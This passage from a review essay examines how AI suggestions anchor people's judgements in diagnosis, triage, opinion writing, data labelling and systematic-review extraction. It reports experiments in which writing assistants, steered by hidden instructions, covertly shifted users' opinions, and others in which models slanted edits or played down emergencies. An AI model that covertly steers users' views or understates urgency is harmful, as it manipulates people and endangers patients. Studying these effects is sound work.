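*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* also tested AI other than a language model. Nine readers assessed brain scans with and without AI, which provides the unaided baseline that the mammogram figures lack. On some scans, the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the markings and 23% with them. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60% to 47%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%, but each level had only three readers, so the lack of any effect may not hold in a larger group.

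Xu and colleagues are more optimistic about doctors than their data support. In their second experiment, 153 primary care doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, and wrong AI suggestions barely lowered their accuracy. But without AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much. The score also stays the same when a doctor replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one.

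Xu and colleagues also tested 320 medical students on the same task and found more "deferential" people among them, meaning people who were never right when the AI was wrong. That measure doesn't distinguish deference from lack of knowledge. Someone who gets 11.5% of cases right will get two out of two wrong about 78% of the time without looking at the AI's answers. The students may well have been easier to sway, as Xu and colleagues believe, but they could have been labelled deferential just because they knew less dermatology.

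Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* still gives the most plausible account of the mechanism. Xu says there that an expert can evaluate an explanation against existing knowledge, while a less experienced user may treat the explanation itself as part of the evidence. This would also explain why experts are sometimes misled. The judges and estate agents in the classic anchoring experiments had long careers but no firm standard for checking a number, and the physicians in Pakistan had to judge errors that the experimenters had designed to go unnoticed. Experience reduces the influence of wrong advice, most clearly in people who have seen very many similar cases, but doesn't eliminate it.

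Less experienced people also have the most to gain. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, model support raised the share of correct stroke treatment decisions from 60% to 85% among non-specialist doctors, but did not significantly improve decisions among expert specialists. A beginner who refused all help to avoid being misled would usually do worse.

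All of these doctors knew they were in an experiment and had to reach their own diagnosis, unlike doctors who edit AI-drafted replies to patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports on a working clinic where a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers checked the specialists' notes for signs of the chatbot's assessments, and a classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had received its reports from notes by doctors who hadn't. The specialists may have kept their independence, or they may have only skimmed the reports, which would limit the influence of both the chatbot's errors and its useful information.

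### What newer models change

Most of these trials used GPT-4o or an older model. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but they have improved less than one might expect at judging how urgent a problem is. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases, running each case ten times per model. The best model, o1-mini, chose correctly between emergency care, ordinary care and self-care 74% of the time. Newer models were no better overall, though reasoning models had become better at identifying cases where self-care was enough.

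OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for consumers in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that the tool underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but told patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to get an assessment within a day or two. When the description included a friend or relative playing down the symptoms, its advice on borderline cases was much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* later compared three models on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three rated some urgent cases as less urgent than they were.

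None of these tests involved members of the public, so they can't show how Bean's trial would turn out today. Giving the models more medical knowledge would not have helped Bean's participants much, since the 2024 models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full facts. The chatbots needed to get those facts from users and then make clear which suggestion mattered. *MedRoundsQA* (2026), in which models question a simulated patient, found that models tend to stop asking too soon. The model that asked the fewest questions stopped after five turns and reached 25% accuracy. Vague or misleading descriptions from the patient also led models to ask generic questions and make wrong diagnoses.

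If developers fixed both problems, so that the chatbot asked for the information it needed and ended with one clear recommendation, many of the people who overlooked a correct suggestion in Bean's trial would probably follow it. But they would also see fewer alternatives when the recommendation was wrong. If the chatbot wrongly told a patient with an emergency to wait until tomorrow, that patient might have been safer with a muddled answer that mentioned the hospital.

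## Writing experiments on opinions

Experiments on opinion writing compare what people write and believe after using a model with what others write and believe without one. Researchers can't count wrong answers, as they can when doctors judge whether a patient should have gone to hospital, because nobody can mark an opinion about the death penalty right or wrong. A difference between randomly assigned groups shows that the model influenced people, but not that it misled them, since people may sensibly change their minds when they meet a good argument.

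### An autocomplete that takes sides

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to reply, in at least five sentences, to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote unaided. The others had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early model far weaker than today's. Whenever they paused, the assistant suggested how to continue, and they could accept its words with the tab key. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to one group that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad.

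Another 500 people then judged the posts sentence by sentence. Unaided writers argued that social media is bad in 38% of their sentences and good in 28%. Each assistant made writers about twice as likely to argue its side. Haste accounts for some of this, because people who finished in under 160 seconds moved about twice as far towards the assistant's side as people who took four to six minutes. But on average, writers wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant.

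A later questionnaire asked participants for their own opinion. Among unaided writers, 35% said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had the favourable assistant. The favourable assistant moved opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19, so the two groups ended up about 0.4 apart. That is roughly half the average gap between high-anchor and low-anchor groups in the classic experiments. The two groups' opinions differed much less than their texts, which were about one standard deviation apart.

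Few participants noticed their assistant's slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. About 20% of those who disagreed thought the assistant had influenced their argument.

Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the task to ask people what they had thought beforehand, because asking earlier might have made them stick to their first answer. The assistants had slightly shifted these recollections too, so some people may not have realised that their opinion had changed. The shift also makes the division into people who agreed and disagreed with the assistant only approximate.

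### Arguments that arrive while people write

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants in total, the second of which dealt with this problem. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone, another had an assistant built on GPT-3.5 that favoured testing and suggested about 24 words at a time, and a third read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing without an assistant.

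On a five-point scale, people who had the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. The assistant also influenced people more than the list did.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for people with criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now GPT-4, leaned left or right depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant began an answer with "In my view", and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People given the assistant moved from their earlier positions towards the AI's, while the control group didn't.

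In the first experiment, about 30% of the people who had an assistant accepted none of its words, and their attitudes shifted as well. Comparing them with the control group isn't a fully randomised test, because they chose to refuse the suggestions. But this choice probably makes the shift harder to detect, because the refusers probably started out further from the AI's position than the average participant. In the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions.

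The experiment shows that autocomplete delivers arguments more effectively than a list does, but the reason is unclear. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the assistant works partly by getting people to put biased views into their own writing. Other features of autocomplete could also be responsible. A suggestion arrives just when the writer is looking for her next sentence and continues what she has already said, whereas she can skim a list and forget it.

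Roughly three quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others right after. Neither reduced the shift. "Nothing helped", Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

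Telling people afterwards that the program was biased resembles the test of discrediting a letter after someone has read it. Their opinions stayed shifted, which counts against deference as the main explanation. This doesn't establish anchoring, though, because the arguments may have persuaded people, and a program's bias doesn't make an argument from the constitution any better or worse.

### Reading suggestions instead of thinking of ideas

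In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied what happens between the pause and the finished sentence. They had 19 people write about social media with the same kind of biased assistant, then played back each session and asked the writer what they had been thinking at each point.

The assistant offered text after participants paused for a second or two, which is often when writers are working out what to say. Participants stopped thinking about their own next words and read the suggestion instead. One said, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

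Participants asked themselves whether they agreed with a suggestion, which is an easier test to pass than whether they would have said it. One person had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong".

After accepting a sentence, people made it their own by rewording it or adding something from their lives. One participant deleted "overall" from a sentence claiming that social media is good for society overall, then explained from personal experience why they agreed with the rest. Suggestions that people rejected could also steer them. Two participants who disliked what they read felt moved to argue against it, so they still ended up writing about the assistant's subject. People felt in control throughout because they could refuse or change anything, but they didn't choose which ideas the assistant suggested.

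Bhat and colleagues then analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 social media experiment, using a language model to sort the text into 20 topics. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text people produced with it. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that a person's post mentioned it by 3.97, or by 1.65 when the analysis counted only the words people typed themselves.

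Both factors probably make the influence look larger than it was. The assistant continued what was already on the page, so someone who had started writing about loneliness was more likely to see suggestions about loneliness. Comparing the groups who used the two assistants gives better evidence, because people were assigned to an assistant at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections.

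The result for self-typed words also suggests how people who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions could still have changed their minds. They may have rejected the assistant's sentence but written their own on the same subject.

Reading the suggestions also took time. The assistants supplied about 31% of the text but made writing only about 7.5% faster. Suggestions stayed on screen for nearly two minutes per session, at least 37 seconds longer than unaided writers' pauses would explain. People would otherwise have spent some of that time thinking of something to say.

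These three studies are less independent than they look. Jakesch, Bhat and Naaman worked on all of them, and most of the numbers in *Reactive Writers* come from people who had already taken part in the first experiment.

### Why writers left three paragraphs in four unchanged

People often ask a model to express a view they already hold. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their study, 1,501 British adults each rated their agreement with three political propositions from 0 to 100, and for each proposition listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three leading models of mid-2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o) then wrote its own paragraph based on the participant's rating, list or paragraph.

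People who were asked to edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion changed it in only 23% of cases, and most changes were small. They preferred the model's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and preferred their own in about 16%. When they preferred the model's paragraph, they said just over half the time that it reflected their opinion better.

The low editing rate could mean that people accepted the text without checking it, as many did in the puzzle experiments. Nobody was going to send the paragraph to a newspaper or an employer, and leaving it alone meant finishing sooner. But people could also have been satisfied with the text. The model had worked from something they had supplied, and they had just put their view into words themselves, so they were much better able to notice a misstatement than the housing volunteer, who first reads about the law in the draft.

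Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without being told that any came from an AI. On 100-point scales, they rated the AI versions 23.4 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer. They also rated the writers 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme. These figures reflect the writers' edits and exclude cases in which the writer preferred her own paragraph. The writers had therefore approved text that made them seem more extreme, although most said they didn't want an AI to do that.

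This favours the first reading, but not decisively. The 4.5-point difference is small, and a writer might accept it to get a clearer paragraph. Some people also state their opinions more timidly than they hold them. The ratings show how an AI paragraph differs from the writer's own, but not which is closer to what she believes.

The type of input is more informative. When the model received only a rating, such as 80 out of 100, it had to generate every reason itself.

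| What the model received | Average change in readers' ratings (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Agreement rating only | 10.5 |
| List of reasons | 10.2 |
| Full paragraph, told to improve it | 6.0 |
| Full paragraph, told to rewrite it | 4.8 |

The editing rate was below 30% for every type of input, even when the paragraph was based on a single number. If people had been satisfied because the paragraph contained their own thinking, they should have edited far more often in that case. Many were apparently content with any reasonable case for their side, much like the participants in *Reactive Writers* who accepted whatever they didn't disagree with. This isn't necessarily careless, since someone who supports a policy may be happy with the usual reasons for it.

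Two follow-up studies suggest that people weren't simply unaware of the problem. In one, pop-up notices, including some saying that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, had no reliable effect on editing. In the other, Röttger and colleagues generated several paragraphs and automatically chose the one predicted to stay closest to the writer's stance. This roughly halved the exaggeration, but people preferred the AI version in only 49% of cases, down from 59%. The more faithful paragraphs also made writers sound less clear and less confident. Both readings therefore seem partly right, since people were satisfied with the paragraphs but seem to have judged them more by how well they read than by how exactly they matched their views.

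The researchers didn't measure whether writers' own opinions changed, but the AI paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than the human ones did. An organisation that lets staff approve such drafts may therefore persuade the public of a slightly stronger view than its staff hold.

### Essays that don't take a side

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that heavy use of a model was associated with more neutral essays, which is almost the opposite of exaggeration. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and another model judged which side each essay took. The share of essays that took no side was nearly 70% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than among people without access to a model.

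Access to a model was random, but participants chose how much to use it. Of the 55 people who could use GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, 28 wrote most of the essay themselves, and 12 of those refused to let it generate any text. The other 27 had it write a large part. People without a firm opinion about money and happiness may be more willing to let a model write for them, and they might have written a neutral essay anyway. Before the task, participants answered questions about their attitudes to AI and writing, but not about their views on money. Comparing all 55 people with the 45 who had no model would avoid this problem, although the light users would dilute any effect.

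Compared with the control group, the heavy users also described their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them. This matters for the British result because it shows people can be satisfied with a text that they don't think sounds like them.

In a second test, which removed the element of choice, Abdulhai and colleagues had three newer models revise 86 essays that students had written about self-driving cars in 2021. The models changed the essays more than the students had in their own revisions, and in a similar direction each time, often towards supporting the cars. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. After a supposed grammar correction, the essay said that America was not ready until it could introduce them efficiently and "truly reap their advantages".

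The instructions explain some of this. The prompt for "minimal" edits told the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length, which is a broader request than minimal editing. In the main comparison, the request to correct grammar came with an expert's comments on the content, and models changed the essays much less when asked to correct grammar without those comments. No writer read or approved the revisions, so this test shows how models change a text but not which changes people would accept.

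Models made British writers seem more extreme and American writers more neutral, most likely because the models were given different information. In the British study, the model always received the writer's position and argued for it. A writer who leaves the whole essay to the model may give it only the question, and without a stated position, a model will often present both sides.

### How ordinary assistants differ from rigged ones

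The biased assistants were much more one-sided than those people normally use. In the social media experiment, judges found that 86% of the assistant's full-sentence suggestions supported the side it was set up to favor. At first, the model went along with people who argued strongly for the other side, so Jakesch and colleagues prevented this by inserting another hidden instruction just before the person's latest sentence. An ordinary autocomplete would probably follow the writer more often, and so strengthen her existing opinion instead of changing it.

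Ordinary models still have leanings. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, to improve real posts on contested topics while preserving each post's voice and meaning. They then used software to score how strongly each text supported or opposed its topic. Models from all five families tested introduced a consistent slant on most topics. Google's Gemma 3, for example, made posts about feminism more favourable and posts about atheism less favourable. The opinion a model gave when asked directly only moderately predicted the slant of its edits.

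These slants were unintended, which makes them closer to everyday use than those of the rigged assistants. But no people took part, so we don't know whether such slants would change a writer's mind.

Even small slants could matter if many people use the same model. Tsirtsis and colleagues examine this with a mathematical model of a social network. Suppose everybody starts at 0.50 on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Their opinion at any time is 20% their original view and 80% what they read from others, and an assistant moves every post 5% of the way towards 0.90. Opinions then settle at the value *x* that satisfies

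*x* = 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × (0.95*x* + 0.05 × 0.90)

which is about 0.57. The first edit moves a post by only 0.02, but the final shift is more than three times as large, because people respond to posts that the assistant has already moved. The size of this effect depends on how much people really copy each other, and 80% is only an illustration. People who also read unedited posts, or talk to friends offline, would move less.

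### Anchoring, self-persuasion or new information

Psychologists have long known that arguments people produce themselves can persuade them more than arguments from others. Sterling Williams-Ceci described three forms of this self-persuasion to Dolan. People may change their opinion to match what they have written, because the mismatch is uncomfortable. They may work out what they think by looking at what they wrote. Or writing may keep one side's arguments in their minds when they answer the survey. Her experiments couldn't distinguish between these.

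The third form is nearly the same as selective accessibility, the theory that anchors work by bringing supporting facts to mind. If it is right, anchoring and self-persuasion hardly differ as explanations.

The assistants may also have simply told people something new. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) supports this explanation for conversations with chatbots. Of eight ways of persuading people, the ones that participants said taught them more also changed their attitudes more. But new information can't easily explain why a list of the AI's arguments had less effect than the assistant, unless people paid less attention to the list.

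Jakesch and colleagues also argue against information as the cause of the change in opinions because writers leaned towards the assistant's side from their first sentence instead of moving gradually. But the assistant was helping to write that sentence, so its slant shows that the text had changed without showing when the writer's opinion did.

Anchoring in the original sense, starting from a given point and adjusting too little, describes the changes in participants' text better than the changes in their opinions. The writer who deleted "overall" and kept the rest of the sentence was adjusting from a starting point supplied by the assistant. Anchoring fits less well for people who rejected every suggestion and still changed their minds. Self-persuasion fits them better, if they wrote about the suggested subjects in their own words. To test this, researchers could show everyone the same suggestions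 but have only half the participants write about the topic. If writing matters, the opinions of that half should shift more.

Researchers also don't know how long the changes last. Both autocomplete studies measured opinions soon after the writing task, and Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift they found was probably temporary. If opinions shift only because the assistant's arguments are fresh in people's minds, the change should fade as people forget them. It could last longer if people have concluded from their own essay that they support standardised testing, especially if they use the same assistant every day.

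## Research tasks: labelling data, setting criteria and summarising evidence

Suppose the housing charity wants to know why landlords keep deposits. It has 500 old letters from tenants, which volunteers sort under headings such as "cleaning", "damage" or "unpaid rent". Social scientists call this coding or annotation, and the document that defines the headings a codebook. To save time, the charity has a language model suggest a heading for each letter, and the volunteers correct its suggestions. The charity then counts the letters under each heading and tells the council that cleaning causes 40% of disputes.

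If volunteers keep too many of the model's "cleaning" labels, their anchored judgements become a statistic that other people rely on, whereas a wrong deadline left in a letter harms one tenant. Readers can discover that a reference is invented by looking it up, but they can't tell from a label whether the volunteer would have chosen a different one without the model.

Researchers usually guard against bad labels by asking several people about each item and taking a majority vote. This removes scattered mistakes, but it can make an error more likely when the annotators all see the same wrong suggestion. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that five annotators answer a yes-or-no question and each independently errs 20% of the time. The majority is then wrong only about 6% of the time. But if all five see the same wrong suggestion and each has a 70% chance of adopting it, the majority adopts it 84%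 of the time.

### Labels on conversations about vaccines

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a preregistered experiment to test how suggestions change the labels people choose. The 410 participants, all online workers, made over 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about the Covid-19 pandemic and vaccination decisions. Workers ticked whichever of 20 labels applied, such as "family and friends" or "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

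A control group worked without suggestions. Three groups saw suggestions from GPT-4, one as a list of tags under the excerpt, one as the same list marked as coming from AI, and one as labels already highlighted on the form. Another group saw a list from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. Both models are now old. Schroeder and colleagues also repeated the comparison between no help and a GPT-4 list on 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston, using a different codebook.

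The suggestions didn't make people faster. On the New York excerpts, workers averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without help and 66 to 91 seconds with it, though some of the extra time went to rating the suggestions. Assisted workers felt more confident in their answers and thought they understood the community better, but they failed the built-in comprehension questions about as often as those without help.

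Without help, the majority chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested for the New York excerpts, compared with 81% to 87% with help, depending on how the suggestions appeared. Assuming the assisted workers would have labelled like the control group without help, the majority accepted roughly 70% to 80% of the suggestions it would have left out. The share of suggested labels that all five people chose rose from 8% to 38% when the labels were already highlighted. Much of this agreement came from people seeing the same suggestions, although researchers normally take agreement as a sign that labels are reliable.

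The suggestions also changed what an analyst would have concluded. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive in the control group's labels, with 4 cases. It had 19 cases and tied for second most common when workers saw a list from GPT-4.

This does not prove that the assisted labels were worse, because the task has no answer key and unaided workers showed only low to medium agreement in a preliminary test. Someone considering 20 boxes for each excerpt will overlook some, so the control group may have missed a few of the 15 extra cases. Experts might also have resisted the suggestions more than these workers did.

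### How a model can end up marking its own work

Researchers also use human labels to measure how good a model is. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the labels that people gave and adds few others. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79. The models' labels were identical in both comparisons, so only the change in the human labels raised the scores.

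A made-up example shows how this works. A model agrees with independent annotators on 60 of 100 yes-or-no items. Other annotators see its labels first and adopt them on half of the remaining 40. Agreement rises to 80, although the model is no better. If *a* is the agreement with independent annotators and *s* is the share of disagreements in which annotators give way to the model, then

measured agreement = *a* + *s*(1 − *a*)

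The effect can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a second model agrees with the independent annotators on 70 items, and its errors are unrelated to the first model's. On the 20 items where annotators accepted the first model's suggestion over their own judgement, the second model had matched the independent label about 14 times and missed it 6 times. With the changed labels, those matches become misses and the misses become matches, so its score falls from 70 to 62. The second model then appears 18 points worse than the first, even though it is better.

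Real models tend to make similar choices, which would make this reversal smaller. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with unaided people. A rival model might therefore also score higher against assisted labels, and all models would look closer to human judgement than they are.

*Beyond the Townhall* (2026), a study of urban planning, used a similar procedure. Two Claude models applied a codebook, and two of the study's authors then reviewed the labels independently of each other. The study reports agreement averaged over the two people and the model. If the reviewers could see the model's labels as they worked, this average probably overstates how well all three would have agreed if they had labelled the data separately.

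### Are the model's labels worse than people's?

Anchoring on a model's labels does harm only if they are worse than the ones people would have chosen. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) examined this with newer models in *Agreement Is Not Quality*. Three trained coders and five models separately applied 72 codes to messages that teachers had sent to an AI platform, so none could be influenced by another's labels. On a scale from 0 (no codes in common) to 1 (identical codes), pairs of human coders averaged 0.52 and human-model pairs 0.30. Most researchers would conclude from this that the models had done worse.

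A fourth education researcher then compared pairs of code sets without knowing where they came from. When she preferred either a human's set or a model's, she chose the human's 51.5% of the time, which is not significantly more often than the model's. She chose GPT-4o's sets over the human coders' only 39.8% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8's 58.8% of the time, though Opus's lead could be due to chance. Schroeder's experiment used a version of GPT-4 older than GPT-4o, so its suggestions may well have drawn people towards worse labels, while those of the best current models might not.

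The averages also hide large differences between codes. When only one of the two sets contained "tiered scaffolding" (support adjusted to pupils' levels), the expert endorsed 86% of the human uses and 27% of the models'. For "inquiry and deep questions", she endorsed 23% of the human uses and 65% of the models'. Someone who accepted all of a model's suggestions would therefore make some counts more accurate and others less so. These are one expert's judgements, and another might have sided with the coders more often.

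A model may also apply a label without following the codebook's definition. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, swapped the definitions of labels for political texts and found that models rarely followed the new ones. If the charity's codebook said that mould doesn't count as "cleaning", a model might still use the everyday meaning of the word, and the volunteers could adopt that meaning. Schroeder and colleagues suspect something similar happened with their label "health education and support". GPT-4 scored 0.20 on it when compared with labels from unaided people, but 0.76 when compared with labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

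Polished wording can also influence people who judge a model's codes, if the codes are free text. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), four evaluators chose between human and model codes without knowing which was which, and preferred the model's 61% of the time. The study suggests that readability may explain this, since the evaluators called the model's codes concise and well formulated. Liu's expert saw only labels from a fixed list, so their wording couldn't influence her. Ratings also varied with difficulty in *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025), where evaluators rated models higher on easy sentences and human coders higher on complex ones.

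### When the draft is a list of ideas

Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, asked four policy experts to choose topics for labelling interviews about India's AI policy. Two received a list of 22 topics that GPT-4 had drawn up, and two worked without it. The pair without the list settled on 27 topics, while the pair with it settled on 12, mostly by merging and deleting the model's topics instead of adding their own.

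All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. GPT-4 had missed five of these, including policing and surveillance, which covered only 6% to 7% of the text but was firmly defended by the experts. A housing volunteer has similar difficulty noticing a claim that the draft letter leaves out, and she has no colleagues who worked without the draft and could point it out.

A longer list isn't necessarily better, and the full group cut the 27 topics down. Each expert also worked on an assigned interview, so the pairs may have found different topics partly because their material differed.

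In a second stage, each expert applied the final list to two new interviews, one with GPT-4's suggestions and one without. They worked at 225 words a minute with suggestions and 96 without. Their agreement with GPT-4, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.72 with suggestions and 0.44 without, so the suggestions influenced even experts' labels. Choi and colleagues call this anchoring, but the experts may also have deferred to the model or skimmed the interviews, which would also explain their speed.

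Other researchers report similar time savings. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026), an overview, cites a study in which a model cut the time to code interviews by 81% with 80% accuracy. Whether 80% accuracy is good enough depends on where the errors fall, since errors concentrated in one category would distort its count much more than errors spread evenly.

Lay people can do well with a model's draft when they know the subject better than the model does. In *If You Had to Pitch Your Ideal Software*, Stadler, Katins and colleagues (2025) had 30 specialists in software design and 30 lay people write user scenarios, stories about what somebody needs from a program. Lay people who had help from a model wrote scenarios comparable to the specialists' in structure and clarity, and did especially well at addressing their audience.

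These lay people could draw on their own experience of work, so they were well placed to notice a false sentence about it. The specialists had to write about somebody else, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Ratings of individual scenarios also can't show whether the model made everyone's ideas more alike, which would matter to a designer who wants to collect a range of needs.

Survey questions drafted by a model probably carry a greater risk, though direct evidence is lacking. If a questionnaire about deposits doesn't ask about unregistered ones, tenants may never mention them, and checking the answers won't reveal the gap.

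### Criteria written before and after seeing an answer

A researcher evaluating a model's advice also has to decide what good advice would contain. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, interviewed ten experts (five dietitians and five mathematics teachers) and ten lay users who had received help from a dietitian or a tutor. Each participant read three requests to a model, such as one for breakfast recommendations, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three answers to each request, all from 2024-era models, and added or revised criteria.

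Before seeing any answers, the experts drew on professional standards for their criteria. One dietitian required cereals to have less than 20% of the recommended daily limit for added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value for fibre and protein. Teachers asked for particular solution methods and for answers that identified a student's exact mistake. Lay users wanted clear lists of ingredients, food within their budget, and steps in simple language. They also cared more than the experts about headings and layout.

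After reading the answers, everyone moved their criteria towards features that the answers contained. A dietitian who had read an answer that began by saying a cereal was a poor choice wrote that a response should say right away whether a product is ideal. Experts who had not mentioned layout began asking for bullet points. The table gives the average number of criteria per person in the nutrition interviews. The "after" columns count only criteria that people added or revised.

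| Subject of the criterion | Dietitians, before | Dietitians, after | Lay users, before | Lay users, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the diet | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow-up questions to the user | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Understandable wording | 0 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

This small qualitative study did not test anchoring. Nobody wrote a second round of criteria without seeing answers, so we can't tell what people would have added by thinking for longer. The dietitians may have had nothing more to say about follow-up questions, and seeing a useful feature is a good reason to ask for it. They also reacted against what they read. One dietitian added a rule excluding diets she considered harmful after an answer recommended them.

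Still, the pattern suggests the same circularity as with labels, because an answer will score well on criteria that people took from it. Lay users are more exposed to this than experts, who already had a detailed list of their own. None of the lay users wrote a criterion about the safety of a diet, even after reading the answers. A model would be of limited help with such gaps. When Szymanski and colleagues gave five models the same exercise, the models' second-round criteria mostly described what the answers contained, without addressing what was missing or wrong.

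### Extracting data from published studies

The best evidence that a model's draft can save time without loss of accuracy comes from systematic reviews, in which researchers gather all the studies on a question. Reviewers copy details such as the number of patients, the dose and the results from each study into a table. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared two ways of doing this within six ongoing reviews. In one, a Claude model extracted the data and a person checked them, while in the other, people did all the work. Adjudicators who didn't know which method had produced an entry judged the differences.

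| | Model's draft, checked by a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Items with major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The comparison covered 9,341 items from 63 studies, and the model's drafts saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The models ranged from Claude 2.1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all far weaker than today's. These figures don't show how often the checkers missed the model's mistakes. The checkers may have relied heavily on the model and still done well because it was usually right.

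Other studies also report large time savings. In *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation*, extraction took about 240 minutes per article by hand, 64.5 minutes with a model and human checking, and 4.5 minutes with the model alone. Checking takes up nearly all of the 64.5 minutes, which makes it tempting to skip. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* found a saving of 22 minutes per study, including human review, and about 90% agreement between the model and human extraction. But human extraction is an imperfect benchmark for accuracy, since people working alone in Gartlehner's comparison got 11% of items wrong.

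Omissions are a problem here too. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) found that models extracted mostly correct information but often left out key details. Missed items were also the most common error under both of Gartlehner's methods. An extraction table has a box for each item, so a gap is easier to see than a missing argument in a letter. But a box may also be empty because the study never reported the figure, and a checker has to search the article to know which is the case.

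Untrained checkers do much worse with errors they don't understand. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly read from it, and the workers had to say whether the figure was correct. The experimenters planted errors modelled on mistakes that language models had made in earlier work. Workers caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, although those rules were on the screen.

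The experiment had no group without suggestions, so some of these misses may reflect how hard the rules are to apply. Workers with a more favourable attitude to AI overlooked more errors. They had stated that attitude a week earlier, unlike participants in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, so their performance can't have influenced it. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers made no difference, though it was small and hard to win. Money combined with feedback did help in the puzzle experiment, perhaps mainly because of the feedback.

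Beck and colleagues also required some workers to correct each figure they rejected. The extra effort led them to reject fewer figures, both wrong and right, so their accuracy hardly changed.

### What separates the good cases

Gartlehner's reviewers and Beck's workers could both check a figure against its source, but a source helps only people who can interpret it. Choi's experts knew their field and still moved towards the model's suggestions, because they couldn't look up the right topics in the interviews. A draft is therefore safest when the reviewer can look up the answer and understand the source.

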